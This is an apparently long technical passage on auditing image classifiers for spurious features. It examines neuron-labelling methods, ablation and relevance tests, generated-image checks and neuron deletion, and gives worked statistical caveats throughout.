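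Two other experiments are easier to interpret because the spurious feature was known. In the first, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on a balanced set, and the other on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group. DEXTER's reports described both classes of the classifier trained on the unbalanced set as biased, and neither class of the other. For the biased classifier, the reports listed gender, but also skin tone, idealised facial features and facial expressions, which the researchers had not deliberately linked to age. An auditor would have had to check all of these.

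The second experiment used the bird classifier. DEXTER found four words for "landbird" ("fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard") and four for "waterbird" ("seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor"). All eight describe backgrounds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words and CLIP to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after standard training and 89.9% when the same method used the true groups. Imperfect labels were evidently good enough here, but the background dominates these pictures, so it is an easy spurious feature to find.

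### LINE: comparing the labels of single neurons

LINE works in a similar way but labels one neuron at a time and needs only that neuron's activations. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The first candidates are ImageNet class names, and the language model uses the scores to propose each new label. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, LINE returns the label with the highest score.

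Zaigrajew and colleagues followed the DEXTER protocol on six of its classes, three with only core features and three with only spurious ones. In their results, LINE's pictures produced higher activations on average than DEXTER's. A high activation shows that the neuron responds to the picture, but not that the label names the right part of it. Zaigrajew and colleagues also list the labels, so readers can check them more directly.

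| Class and human judgement | DEXTER's labels | LINE's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep, core | tractor, truck, tractor, truck, ford | golfcart, european fire salamander, tractor, pickup, limousine |
| Daisy, core | flower, daisy, daisy, daisy, daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo, ground beetle, spiny, daisy, tick spider |
| Rifle, core | pistol, gun, rifle, gun, pistol | revolver, tripod, grand piano, gun accessory, revolver |
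| Patio, spurious | porch, chair, window, residence, room | sliding door, oxcart, ipod, golfcart, barber chair |
| Bathing cap, spurious | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
| Seat belt, spurious | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |

Suppose an auditor flags every label that names neither the object nor something closely related to it. With DEXTER's labels, the auditor would flag none of the core features and 14 of the 15 spurious features, missing only "porch". With LINE's labels, the auditor would also flag 14 spurious features, missing "shower cap", but would wrongly flag seven core features. Other readers might apply this rule slightly differently, for example by accepting "tripod" as closely related to a rifle.

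Exposing 14 of the 15 spurious features is weak evidence that DEXTER's labels are right. A label picked at random would almost never resemble the class, so random labels would expose nearly all of the spurious features too. They would also wrongly flag nearly all of the core features, so the number of these false alarms is a better test. DEXTER had none, but 15 core features are too few to be sure that its false alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were 18%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

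Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the two methods' labels agree strongly for the core classes, but only two of the 15 pairs are identical, and about six more are close, such as "pistol" and "revolver". Some of the other mismatches may not be simple errors. A sulphur-crested cockatoo is white and yellow, like many daisies, so that neuron might respond to the colours rather than the petals. To check this, the auditor would have to compare the neuron's responses to white and yellow objects with its responses to daisies of other colours.

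A flagged label may also fail to identify the spurious feature. "Population" and "graduation attire" are labels for the same bathing-cap neuron, and neither gives the auditor much to test. Zaigrajew and colleagues say LINE failed to find the feature this neuron responds to, partly because none of the method's starting labels was related to it.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Zaigrajew and colleagues mainly test labels with a benchmark called CoSy. An image generator makes pictures from the label, and the benchmark measures how often such a picture activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph does. This probability, known as the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one. LINE averaged 0.95 across six networks, and the next best method averaged 0.84.

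An imprecise label can still have a high AUC. For one neuron in a ResNet50, three methods chose the labels "chameleon", "lizard" and "viper", and all three scored at least 0.98. The benchmark also favours LINE somewhat, because both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its average fell slightly, to 0.93.

They therefore added a test on ordinary photographs. A model that compares images with text estimated how well the label fitted each photograph in a large set, and they correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods, but it was only 0.047.

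Labels can be correct even when the correlation is this low. In Yan and colleagues' simulation of a rare feature, the neuron is active on 90% of the images with the feature and 4.9% of the others. Treating its activation as on or off gives an AUC of 0.93 but a correlation of only 0.12, because most of the images that activate the neuron do not show the feature. Errors in the text-and-image model would lower the correlation further. Still, the low correlation is a reason not to treat a label as a full description of the neuron. Joining LINE's three best labels for each neuron raised the average correlation to 0.072, which suggests that a single label often leaves something out.

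One neuron in a network trained on pictures of places shows how this happens. LINE's best starting label was "pool table", followed by "dumbbell" and "barbell". In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored much higher. Most later proposals were also about weights, and the final label does not mention pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to focus on the highest-scoring idea and miss a neuron's other meanings. But it keeps a list of every label it tried, so an auditor can search them all.

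An auditor can also test a label by editing photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs that strongly activated the neuron. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to almost zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so someone has to check the edited photographs. Such checks are slow, and so are studies with human judges. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which used crowd workers to compare neuron descriptions, covers only a few networks and layers because time and money were limited.

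### Whether a label would survive a different set of images

A label also depends on which images happen to be in the set. Yan and colleagues give mathematical limits on the resulting error. For the AUC, here measured on labelled photographs, the difference between the score on a random sample and the true score is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no larger than

r = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2 · ρ · (1 − ρ) · n) )

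where n is the number of images, m is the number of candidate labels and ρ is the share of images that show the feature. The formula contains m because every extra candidate is another chance for a wrong label to score well by luck.

With 50,000 images, 1,000 candidate labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 for a feature in 5% of the images and 0.33 for a feature in 0.1%. A limit of 0.33 is most of the range between a useless label and a perfect one. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the limit for the rarer feature falls to 0.06. These are worst-case limits and the usual error is smaller, but they show why a rare watermark is much harder to label reliably than a common background.

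Choosing another score does not necessarily solve the problem. Yan and colleagues found that plain accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, stabilizes fastest as the sample grows. But accuracy is nearly useless for rare features. In their simulation, a label for the rare feature agrees with the neuron on 95.08% of images, while a label for something that appears in no image would agree on 95%, because the neuron is inactive on that many.

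Yan and colleagues measure stability directly with the bootstrap. They draw many random samples from the image set, allowing repeats, and label the neuron again using each sample. If the label is "water" for 60 of 100 samples and "sky" for the other 40, it is unstable. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, provided that certain statistical assumptions hold. An auditor who searched every label in that set would miss fewer spurious neurons but would have more false alarms to inspect.

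A label that stays the same under resampling can still be wrong, because resampling cannot add a feature that is missing from the image set or the list of candidates.

### From label errors to audit errors

None of these tests gives the error rates of a real audit, but assumed rates can show what to expect. Suppose that 2% of a layer's 2,048 neurons, or about 41, respond to spurious features, that 60% of these are labeled correctly, and that 5% of the other neurons have labels that wrongly look suspicious. A search for suspicious labels would then return about 125 neurons, of which only about 25 respond to spurious features, and would miss the other 16 that do.

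Most of the results are wrong because harmless neurons are much more common than spurious ones. The next table shows two ways to lower the share of wrong results. The last row uses the counts from Salient ImageNet, where each item is a pair of a class and one of its five most important neurons. The error rates in every row are assumptions.

| Search | Items searched | Spurious | Correctly found | False alarms | Share of results that are right |
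|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, 5% false alarms | 2,048 | 41 | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Whole layer, 1% false alarms | 2,048 | 41 | 25 | 20 | 55% |
| Five most important neurons per class, 5% false alarms | 1,160 | 160 | 96 | 50 | 66% |

It makes sense to rank the neurons by importance before reading their labels, because the auditor then spends less time on neurons that the classifier hardly uses. However, the auditor may miss spurious features that matter in only a few images.

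Several neurons often respond to the same feature, which makes the feature easier to detect but harder to remove. Suppose five neurons respond to watermarks and each has a 60% chance of a correct label, independently of the others. The chance that at least one label is correct is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%, but the chance that all five are correct is 0.6^5, or 8%. On average, an auditor who searches the labels would find three of the five neurons, and the classifier may continue to depend on the ones the search missed.

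The independence assumption probably overstates the chance of finding at least one watermark neuron. If the labelling software's vocabulary lacks the word "watermark", it will mislabel all five neurons. If the five labels were always right or wrong together, the chance of finding at least one neuron would be 60%, the same as the chance of finding all five. Real labels probably fall between this extreme and full independence. An auditor who has found one watermark neuron should therefore not rely on labels to find the rest, and can use its exemplars to search for neurons that respond to similar images.

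## Measuring whether the classifier uses a suspect neuron

A correct neuron label shows that a network contains a feature, but the network's predictions may not depend on that feature. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports that some neurons responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, but restoring them did not improve the reconstructed picture. An auditor who has found a palm-tree neuron still has to measure how it affects the class scores.

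### From a neuron's contribution to the prediction

For a neuron that feeds the final layer, the auditor can calculate this exactly. Neuron j adds its weight times its activation, w_cj · a_j, to the score of class c, and ablating the neuron removes that term and nothing else. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes with these invented weights:

score(ox) = 2 × horns + 1.5 × palm trees
score(water buffalo) = 1 × horns + 2 × grey skin + 0.5 × palm trees

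Both pictures in the table show an ox under palm trees.

| | Ox in full view | Ox half hidden by a cart |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (horns, grey skin, palm trees) | 3, 0.5, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Ox score and water buffalo score | 9 and 5 | 5 and 4 |
| The same scores without the palm-tree neuron | 6 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Prediction before and after | ox, ox | ox, water buffalo |

The palm-tree neuron contributes 3 points to "ox" and 1 point to "water buffalo" in both pictures. Deleting it therefore shrinks the lead of "ox" by 2 points each time. The first ox has a lead of 4 and keeps its label, while the second has a lead of 1 and loses it. In general, deleting neuron j reduces the lead of class c over class d by

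(w_cj − w_dj) · a_j

and the prediction changes if this is larger than the lead. If both classes had a weight of 1.5 for palm trees, deleting the neuron would lower the ox score by the same 3 points but would never change the choice between the two.

A large weight alone is a poor sign of importance. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the largest 10% of a network's weights with the 10% whose deletion reduced accuracy the most. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The study examined single connections, so its results apply only indirectly to whole neurons.

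In the second picture, deleting a spurious neuron turned a right answer into a wrong one. This will happen often on ordinary test images, because those images do show oxen with palm trees. A drop in accuracy after ablation shows that the classifier uses the neuron, but to learn whether the neuron does harm, the auditor has to compare images in which the feature helps with images in which it doesn't. *BiasFlow* (2026) measures this difference for a direction in the network's activations, which may combine many neurons. The method removes the direction, measures the drop in accuracy separately for images related and unrelated to the spurious feature, and subtracts one drop from the other. Drops of 12 points and 1 point, for example, would give a gap of 11. A large gap doesn't prove that the direction is purely spurious, since it may also carry information about the object.

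### Ablation and relevance scores for deeper neurons

A neuron in an earlier layer has no weight connecting it directly to a class score, so it affects the scores only through the later layers, which may amplify its signal, cancel it or filter it out. To measure its effect, the auditor ablates the neuron by setting its whole map to zero, runs the later layers as usual and compares the class scores with the originals. This needs no assumptions about the later layers, but takes a separate run for every neuron.

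Relevance scores take less computation. Dreyer and colleagues compute them with a method that *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced. The method starts from one class score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons that produced it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. Adding up a neuron's shares over all positions in its map gives one number, and a single backward pass gives this number for every neuron. For neurons that feed the final layer, it is close to weight times activation. A positive value means that the neuron pushes the prediction up, and a negative value means that it pushes the prediction down, as *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) explains.

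A neuron's relevance describes its contribution to a score, which doesn't always show what would happen without the neuron. The palm-tree neuron above has a relevance of 3 for "ox" in both pictures, but only one of the predictions depends on it. An auditor who ranks neurons by relevance may also flag one that raises the scores of all the competing classes equally.

Ablation can miss a neuron that the classifier uses if another neuron can produce the same effect. Suppose a later neuron takes the value 1 if the picture contains palm trees, a cart or both. In a picture with both, deleting either the palm-tree neuron or the cart neuron alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the value to 0. A relevance method that split the credit equally would give each of them 0.5.

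*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports a possible case of neurons compensating for one another in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Ablating any one of five selected neurons left accuracy on 200 questions at 54.5%. Ablating all five lowered it to 52.5%, while ablating five random neurons had no effect. The drop amounts to only four questions, so the experiment illustrates compensation but doesn't prove it. In language models, later components also partly make up for a deleted one, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can therefore underestimate a component's importance.

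Ablation can also overestimate importance. If a neuron usually has an activation of 0.4 even on pictures without palm trees, setting it to zero gives the layers above it an unusual input, and some of the damage may come from this disturbance. To control for this, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares deleting a block of layers with disturbances of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the block computed. If both do equal damage, the deletion provides little evidence about the block's function.

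In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested eight sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for landing gear, in a classifier of 70 aircraft families. For each feature, he blurred the image patch that activated it and, separately, set the feature to zero inside the network. Blurring the landing gear removes it for every neuron in the network, while zeroing the feature removes one internal signal and leaves the image intact. As controls, he blurred a random patch and zeroed a random feature. Because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, he also measured the effect of using the reconstructed activations with no feature removed.

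Researchers check relevance scores by ablation too. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes tests that disturb or insert sets of channels according to their relevance and measure how the output changes. If the scores are good, the highest-ranked channels should have the largest effect. An auditor could reasonably do the same on a small scale, using relevance to choose a few dozen neurons and ablation to test them.

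### "Fishing" and "pink" neurons in a satellite-image classifier

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, the paper that introduced Describe-and-Dissect, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) show how far a neuron's label can be from its use. To audit a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset with ten land-cover classes, they labelled the neurons in its last block of layers and counted the words in the labels. "Fishing" was the most common, with 853 of the block's 2,048 neurons (41.65%), and "pink" and "purple" together made up 609 (29.74%).

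Neither label sounds like a sensible basis for recognising land cover. Bai and colleagues deleted each group in turn and measured accuracy for every class.

| Class | No deletion | "Fishing" deleted | "Pink" and "purple" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual crop | 95.00% | 95.00% | 88.33% |
| Forest | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0.00% |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 93.67% | 93.67% | 0.00% |
| Highway | 96.00% | 96.00% | 62.00% |
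| Industrial | 96.80% | 96.80% | 0.00% |
| Pasture | 91.50% | 91.50% | 0.00% |
| Permanent crop | 90.80% | 90.80% | 18.80% |
| Residential | 98.67% | 98.67% | 0.00% |
| River | 92.80% | 92.80% | 76.00% |
| Sea or lake | 97.33% | 97.33% | 0.00% |
| Average | 95.26% | 95.26% | 24.33% |

An auditor who had only read the labels would have worried most about fishing, which turned out to be irrelevant to the classification. But it is suspicious that deleting the 853 neurons didn't change any class's accuracy by even a hundredth of a point. If they had even a small effect on the scores, a few borderline predictions should have changed. The most likely explanation is that these neurons are inactive on satellite images.

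This might also explain the label. Bai and colleagues took the exemplars from EuroSAT combined with ImageNet and Broden, two collections of mostly everyday pictures. A neuron that is inactive on satellite images could still respond weakly to a photograph of a fishing trip. If a neuron is inactive on every image, all images tie for the highest activation, and its exemplars are whichever ones the software lists first. Every such neuron would then get the same exemplars and probably much the same label.

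The pink and purple neurons clearly matter, but the zero accuracies do not mean that the classifier recognised every forest by its pinkness. If the 853 "fishing" neurons are inactive, the 609 deleted neurons are about half of the 1,195 that remain. Deleting that many lowers some class scores much more than others, so a few classes score highest for almost every image. The classifier probably assigned most of the forests and lakes to one of the four classes that kept some accuracy.

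The experiment has no control for how much of the damage comes from the number of neurons deleted. The "fishing" neurons are a poor control if they were already inactive. For a different network, Tile2Vec, Bai and colleagues deleted random neurons while leaving the classifier on top unchanged. Removing a random 23% of the first layer lowered accuracy from 71.63% to 45.0%, not far above the 35.96% from always choosing the most common class. Removing a similar share of the third layer lowered accuracy by only about five points. A better control for the EuroSAT result would be to delete random groups of 609 neurons that are as active on satellite images as the pink and purple ones.

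Bai and colleagues conclude that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the six classes that fell to zero. This is possible, but colour can also be a legitimate clue to land cover. Forests, bare fields and water reflect light differently, and a slight purple tint may come from the land itself. The correlation would be spurious if the tint came from, say, the season or the processing of the images, and so disappeared in pictures taken under other conditions.

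The label "pink" may also be a poor one. The neurons' strongest activations may come from vivid photographs of flowers and clothes, while on satellite images the same neurons respond to a texture that shares some property with those photographs. Ablation cannot test this, because it removes the neurons regardless of their label. An auditor could relabel the neurons using only satellite images, and then shift the colours of the test images slightly. If the classifier's predictions barely changed, it would be using something other than pink. I expect the label is at least partly wrong, because the classifier does well on forests and lakes, which are seldom pink.

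### An audit of the class "ox"

The satellite audit began with labels and tested their importance afterwards. Dreyer and colleagues combine the two in one chart. For the class "ox" they wrote down 16 valid phrases, such as "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body", and about 20 spurious ones, including "savanna", "cart" and the palm trees, Indian people and watermarks that the unmatched neurons had revealed. SemanticLens then compares each neuron's exemplars with both lists. With the same score_k(q) as in the similarity search, the two alignment scores are

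a_k^valid = max of score_k(q) over the valid phrases
a_k^spur = max of score_k(q) over the spurious phrases

Ideally, every neuron that matters for the class has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. A positive spurious score warns that the classifier may rely on a spurious feature. If neither score is positive, the neuron matches nothing on the lists, and someone should look at its exemplars. Both scores can be positive, as with a neuron that responds to brown fur on grassland.

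The chart plots one score against the other and draws each neuron as a dot sized by its relevance. Dreyer and colleagues used the neuron's highest relevance on any test image of the class and left out neurons that never reached 2.8%. Unlike the average that Singla and Feizi used, the maximum can reveal a watermark that appears in only one of a class's 50 or so test images, but a large dot may also reflect a single odd image.

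The audit covered a ResNet50 and a VGG-16. In the ResNet, one neuron reached a relevance of 60.8%, compared with a maximum of 8.0% in VGG-16, which suggests that the ResNet concentrates its evidence in fewer neurons. Both networks used neurons for carts and savannahs, but only the ResNet used neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks.

A neuron with a high valid score can still respond to a spurious feature. Dreyer and colleagues traced the relevance of a "long fur" neuron back one more layer and found that it drew on a neuron for grass, so it seems to respond to long-furred animals on green grass. They give this neuron the same number, 179, as the neuron for Indian people, so either one of the numbers is a misprint or the neuron has more than one meaning. In both cases, the label "long fur" would pass the audit unless someone looked further.

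Relevance is an estimate, so Dreyer and colleagues also tested the classifier's outputs. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures containing only spurious features, then compared the "ox" scores on these pictures with those on real test images of oxen. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen ox image scores higher than a randomly chosen generated one. When the prompt named an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone, the AUC was above 0.98 for the ResNet. When the prompt described an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" ranked among the top five of the 1,000 classes for more than half of the pictures.

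A simple explanation is that the final layer adds the features' contributions together. If a class needs 6 points to compete and each of three spurious features contributes 2.5, no single feature is enough, but all three together give 7.5. An auditor who tested the features one at a time would have found very little.

The comparison between the networks is the best evidence that the neuron-level audit found a real reliance on palm trees in the ResNet. The ResNet reacted to palm trees much more than VGG-16 did, as expected if only the ResNet uses them as evidence for an ox. With a savannah in place of the palm trees, both networks had an AUC below 0.9.

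The AUC is harder to interpret because it compares "ox" scores across pictures, whereas the classifier mislabels a picture as "ox" only if "ox" outscores the other classes on that picture. An AUC of 0.98 could therefore occur with many such mistakes or none. Image generators also learn from photographs in which carts and oxen appear together, so some of the pictures might contain an unrequested ox. Somebody has to check for oxen before counting a high "ox" score as an error.

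### Who decides what is valid

Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 more ImageNet classes, using a list of roughly 15 valid phrases for each. No class relied on valid features alone. Besides the dark-skin neuron in "steel drum", the relevant neurons included one for snow in "shovel" and one for children in "screwdriver".

These examples are plausible spurious features, but the general result depends on a strict criterion, under which a class fails if even one neuron is unmatched. Suppose an auditor examined ten neurons per class and each neuron had an independent 70% chance of matching a valid phrase. Each class would then have about a 3% chance of passing (0.7^10), and there would be a 47% chance that all 26 classes failed. So the result is compatible with classifiers that mostly use sensible features.

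Whether a neuron counts as spurious also depends on the lists of valid phrases. The list for "red fox" includes "Running through snow" and "Camouflaged in grass", the list for "pier" includes "Open water view", and the list for "honeycomb" includes "Bees crawling over it". A snow neuron would therefore count as valid evidence for a fox but as a problem for a shovel, even though snow is part of neither. The list for "steel drum" describes the metal, the shape and the stand but not a player, so any neuron for people would fall outside it.

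An auditor may have good reasons to count such features as valid. Water is nearly part of the definition of a pier, and in some applications it does no harm if a classifier relies on snow to recognize foxes. But another auditor could judge the features differently and make the same network look better or worse. Anyone who reports that a classifier uses only valid features should publish the list of what they counted as valid along with the result.

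### Generating images that raise or lower one neuron

Ablation changes the network, whereas *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) changes an image to make a chosen neuron more or less active and examines the effect on the prediction. Unlike the ox test, this method does not require the auditor to describe the feature in words.

1. Start from a real photograph, such as one of a fiddler crab on a beach, and find the inputs with which Stable Diffusion reproduces it. These inputs are a pattern of random noise and the numbers that encode the text prompt.
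2. Mark the pixels that belong to the crab.
3. Adjust the inputs in small steps so that the neuron's activation rises, with a penalty for any change to the crab.
4. Repeat from the same starting point, this time lowering the activation.
5. Compare the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" on the two new images.

Writing x for the new image, x_0 for the photograph and S for a mask that is 1 on the crab and 0 elsewhere, step 3 looks for the image that maximises

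a_n(x) − λ · ‖S · (x − x_0)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The actual method adds a similar penalty on the generator's compressed version of the image. Adjusting the generator's inputs instead of the pixels keeps the picture realistic. Direct changes to pixels can raise a neuron's activation through patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to neurons that the crowd workers of Salient ImageNet had judged spurious. Raising the activation of the "fiddler crab" neuron added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. The "prairie chicken" neuron had the same effect on dry grass. The animals changed little, but the classifier's confidence in the correct class changed dramatically. The altered images that Singla and Feizi had shown their workers activated the neurons more strongly, but they consisted largely of artificial patterns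 and mostly lowered the classifier's confidence in the class.

A stricter test starts from a picture of something else. If raising the suspect feature is enough to produce the class, the feature can cause false positives. Augustin and colleagues tried this with combinations of neurons that Neuhaus and colleagues had earlier flagged as harmful. To find such combinations, one lists the contributions of all N neurons to class c for each of its training images,

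ψ(x) = (w_c1 · a_1, …, w_cN · a_N)

and uses principal component analysis to find the directions v_1, v_2, … along which these lists vary most. Direction l then contributes

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − mean of ψ) · v_l)

to the class score. Adding up α_l over all the directions gives exactly the difference between the image's score and the average score of the class. This is the same sum of weights and activations as in the palm-tree example, regrouped so that neurons which vary together count as one feature.

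For "great white shark", one of these directions corresponds to water. Augustin and colleagues increased the activation along it in a picture of a fireboat and in one of an alligator. In both, the surface of the water changed and the classifier predicted "great white shark", though the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing like a shark had appeared. This is stronger evidence of a harmful dependence than a drop in accuracy after ablation, because it shows that the feature can produce the prediction without the object.

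Augustin and colleagues also measured where eight neurons were active in the generated images. For the four neurons judged spurious, between 77% and 86% of the heatmap lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the four judged core. They acknowledge that these shares are probably too high for both groups, because the penalty protects the object and so forces most changes into the background.

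Unlike ablation, the method cannot isolate a single neuron. Adding sand to a picture activates every neuron that responds to sand, so a change in the prediction shows that the classifier depends on sand, but not that it depends on the neuron the auditor started from. To test that neuron, the auditor could ablate it and run the classifier on the generated image again. If the confidence hardly changed, other neurons must be carrying the same information.

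An edit that doesn't change the prediction is also weak evidence that a neuron is harmless. The optimisation may not reach a high activation, the mask may cover the wrong part of the picture, and Stable Diffusion may be unable to draw what the neuron responds to. This last problem is a particular concern for specialised images. Dreyer and colleagues had no suitable generator for skin lesions, so they tested their skin-cancer classifier by adding rulers, plasters and reddened skin to existing photographs.

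## Deleting neurons that respond to written text

The simplest way to repair a classifier that depends on a spurious neuron is to delete that neuron permanently. Hernandez and colleagues tried this in the last experiment of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, using MILAN's labels to choose the neurons. They introduced the spurious feature themselves, so they could measure how much of the damage the deletions undid.

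### Class names in the corner of the picture

The researchers took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of the images. A network can classify those images correctly from the text alone, but it also has to learn what the objects look like to classify the rest.

The conflict test set has 100 other images of each class, each with a random class name in the corner. It imitates attacks in which a misleading word on an object changes a classifier's prediction. If all ten names are equally likely, a classifier that relied only on the names would be right on about 10% of these images.

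Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a smaller network in the same family as the ResNet-50, from random weights. They held out a tenth of the training images as a validation set and stopped training when the loss on it had not improved for four passes through the data. The network classified 58.8% of the conflict images correctly, compared with 69.9% when there was no misleading text. It evidently used the objects most of the time, but the text lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points.

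This gap probably understates the effect of a wrong name, because about one image in ten gets the right name by chance. If the network classified 90% of those images correctly, its accuracy on the others would be 55.3%, or 14.6 points below 69.9%. But the lettering also covers part of the picture, which could lower accuracy even in a network that doesn't respond to written names. A second test set with meaningless strings of the same size would separate the two effects.

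### Choosing which neurons to delete

MILAN labelled 1,024 neurons, and 300 of the labels contained "text", "word" or "letter". One of these neurons, labelled "words and letters", responded to the written names for airliners and trucks. Hernandez and colleagues take the count of 300 as confirmation that the network used substantial capacity to detect text.

The true number of text neurons could be lower. The researchers inspected the face neurons by hand but do not report inspecting the text neurons, and they do not specify whether their search for "text" matched only whole words. If it did not, it would also return "textured surfaces". Ordinary ImageNet photographs also contain some writing, such as on signs and packaging, so a network trained on the same ten classes without the added names would probably have text neurons as well. Labelling such a network would show how many of the 300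 come from the planted names.

The researchers then ranked the 300 neurons. They deleted each one alone, measured the validation accuracy, and restored it:

importance(j) = validation accuracy of the full network − validation accuracy without neuron j

Finally, they deleted the neurons one after another, starting with the least important, and measured accuracy on the conflict set after each deletion.

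Deletion begins with the neurons that matter least on the validation images. These neurons can still do harm when the writing in an image names the wrong class. This harm doesn't show up on the validation images because they are like the training images, so any writing in their corners is correct. Suppose the object alone gives the right class a lead of 3 points over its closest rival, and the writing adds 4 points to whichever class it names. One text neuron supplies 2 of those 4 points.

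| Writing in the corner | Lead of the right class | Lead without the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Right name | 7 | 5 |
| Name of the rival | −1 | 1 |

Deleting the neuron changes no prediction on the first two kinds of image, which are the only kinds in the validation set. The neuron therefore has zero importance and is deleted early, which corrects the predictions on the third kind.

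The ranking works less well when the object is hard to recognise. Suppose the right class is 3 points behind based on the object alone, but leads by 1 when the right name is written on the image. If deleting the neuron puts the right class 1 point behind again, the network gets that validation image wrong. The neuron then looks important and stays in the network longer, because the network needs it to read the name. An auditor who knows which validation images contain writing could avoid this by ranking the neurons only on images without any.

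The order is also partly due to chance. The validation set has about 1,000 images, so each image accounts for about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the scores of many of the 300 neurons probably differ by only one or two images.

### How much the deletions helped

The table gives accuracy on the conflict set, with the share of the 11.1-point gap that each edit closed.

| Edit | Conflict accuracy | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
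|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | – | – |
| All neurons ranked, without labels | under 59.8% | under 1 | under 9% |
| 8 text neurons, stopping point chosen on validation images | 61.9% | 3.1 | 28% |
| 13 text neurons, stopping point chosen on conflict images | 63.7% | 4.9 | 44% |

The conflict set has 1,000 images, so the gain of 4.9 points means the network classified 49 more correctly overall. Its error rate fell from 41.2% to 36.3%, a relative reduction of 12%. That is a fair improvement for deleting 13 neurons without retraining. But more than half of the gap remained, and Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the edit does not completely remove the network's reliance on text.

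The second row of the table is the control for the ranking. Deleting neurons that don't improve validation accuracy, or that slightly lower it, might improve a network regardless of what those neurons respond to. To test this, the researchers ignored the labels, ranked all 1,024 neurons in the same way, and deleted them in that order. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

Even this small gain could have come from text neurons. If the ranking were unrelated to the labels, about 4 of the first 13 neurons would be text neurons by chance (13 × 300 / 1,024). If each text neuron contributed equally to the 4.9 points, these would account for about 1.4. The observed gain was smaller, so it gives no evidence that deleting the other neurons helped. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that the labels were useful.

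All these figures come from one network trained on one set of ten classes. Another training run would produce different neurons and a different order of deletion, and a single run can't show how much the gain would vary between runs.

### Where to stop deleting

The researchers chose the number of neurons to delete, 13, by looking at accuracy on the conflict set. Someone repairing a classifier usually cannot do this. If they had many images in which the spurious feature accompanied the wrong class, they could have trained the classifier on them, and if they have only a few, they need them for the final test.

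Choosing the best point on the test curve also inflates the result. Suppose the deletions were useless and each changed the outcome on 10 of the 1,000 test images, with every change equally likely to be for better or worse. After 25 deletions, the highest point on the curve would still be about 11 images above the start on average, an apparent gain of 1.1 points. The control without labels gained less than this, under one point.

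Hernandez and colleagues therefore also report a stopping rule that uses only the validation set, which is to delete as many neurons as possible before validation accuracy "permanently decreases". If the accuracies after zero to five deletions were 79.0, 79.4, 79.2, 79.5, 79.1 and 78.8, and kept falling after that, the rule would be to stop at three deletions. The dip after the second deletion does not count because accuracy recovered. In the experiment, the rule led to 8 deletions and a gain of 3.1 points.

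This is the fairer figure for practice because it estimates what an auditor would gain without access to the conflict set. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures how much information has leaked from the test set by the difference between the two ways of choosing. By that measure, the leak here is 1.8 points, more than a third of the headline gain.

In other experiments, the whole gain depended on the leak. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to find features that work equally well across several training sets. One test used Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with a planted colour cue whose relation to the right answer differs from set to set. The table shows accuracy on sets that the networks had not trained on.

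| Images used to choose the settings | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Images like the test images | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| Images like the training images | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training set, held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |

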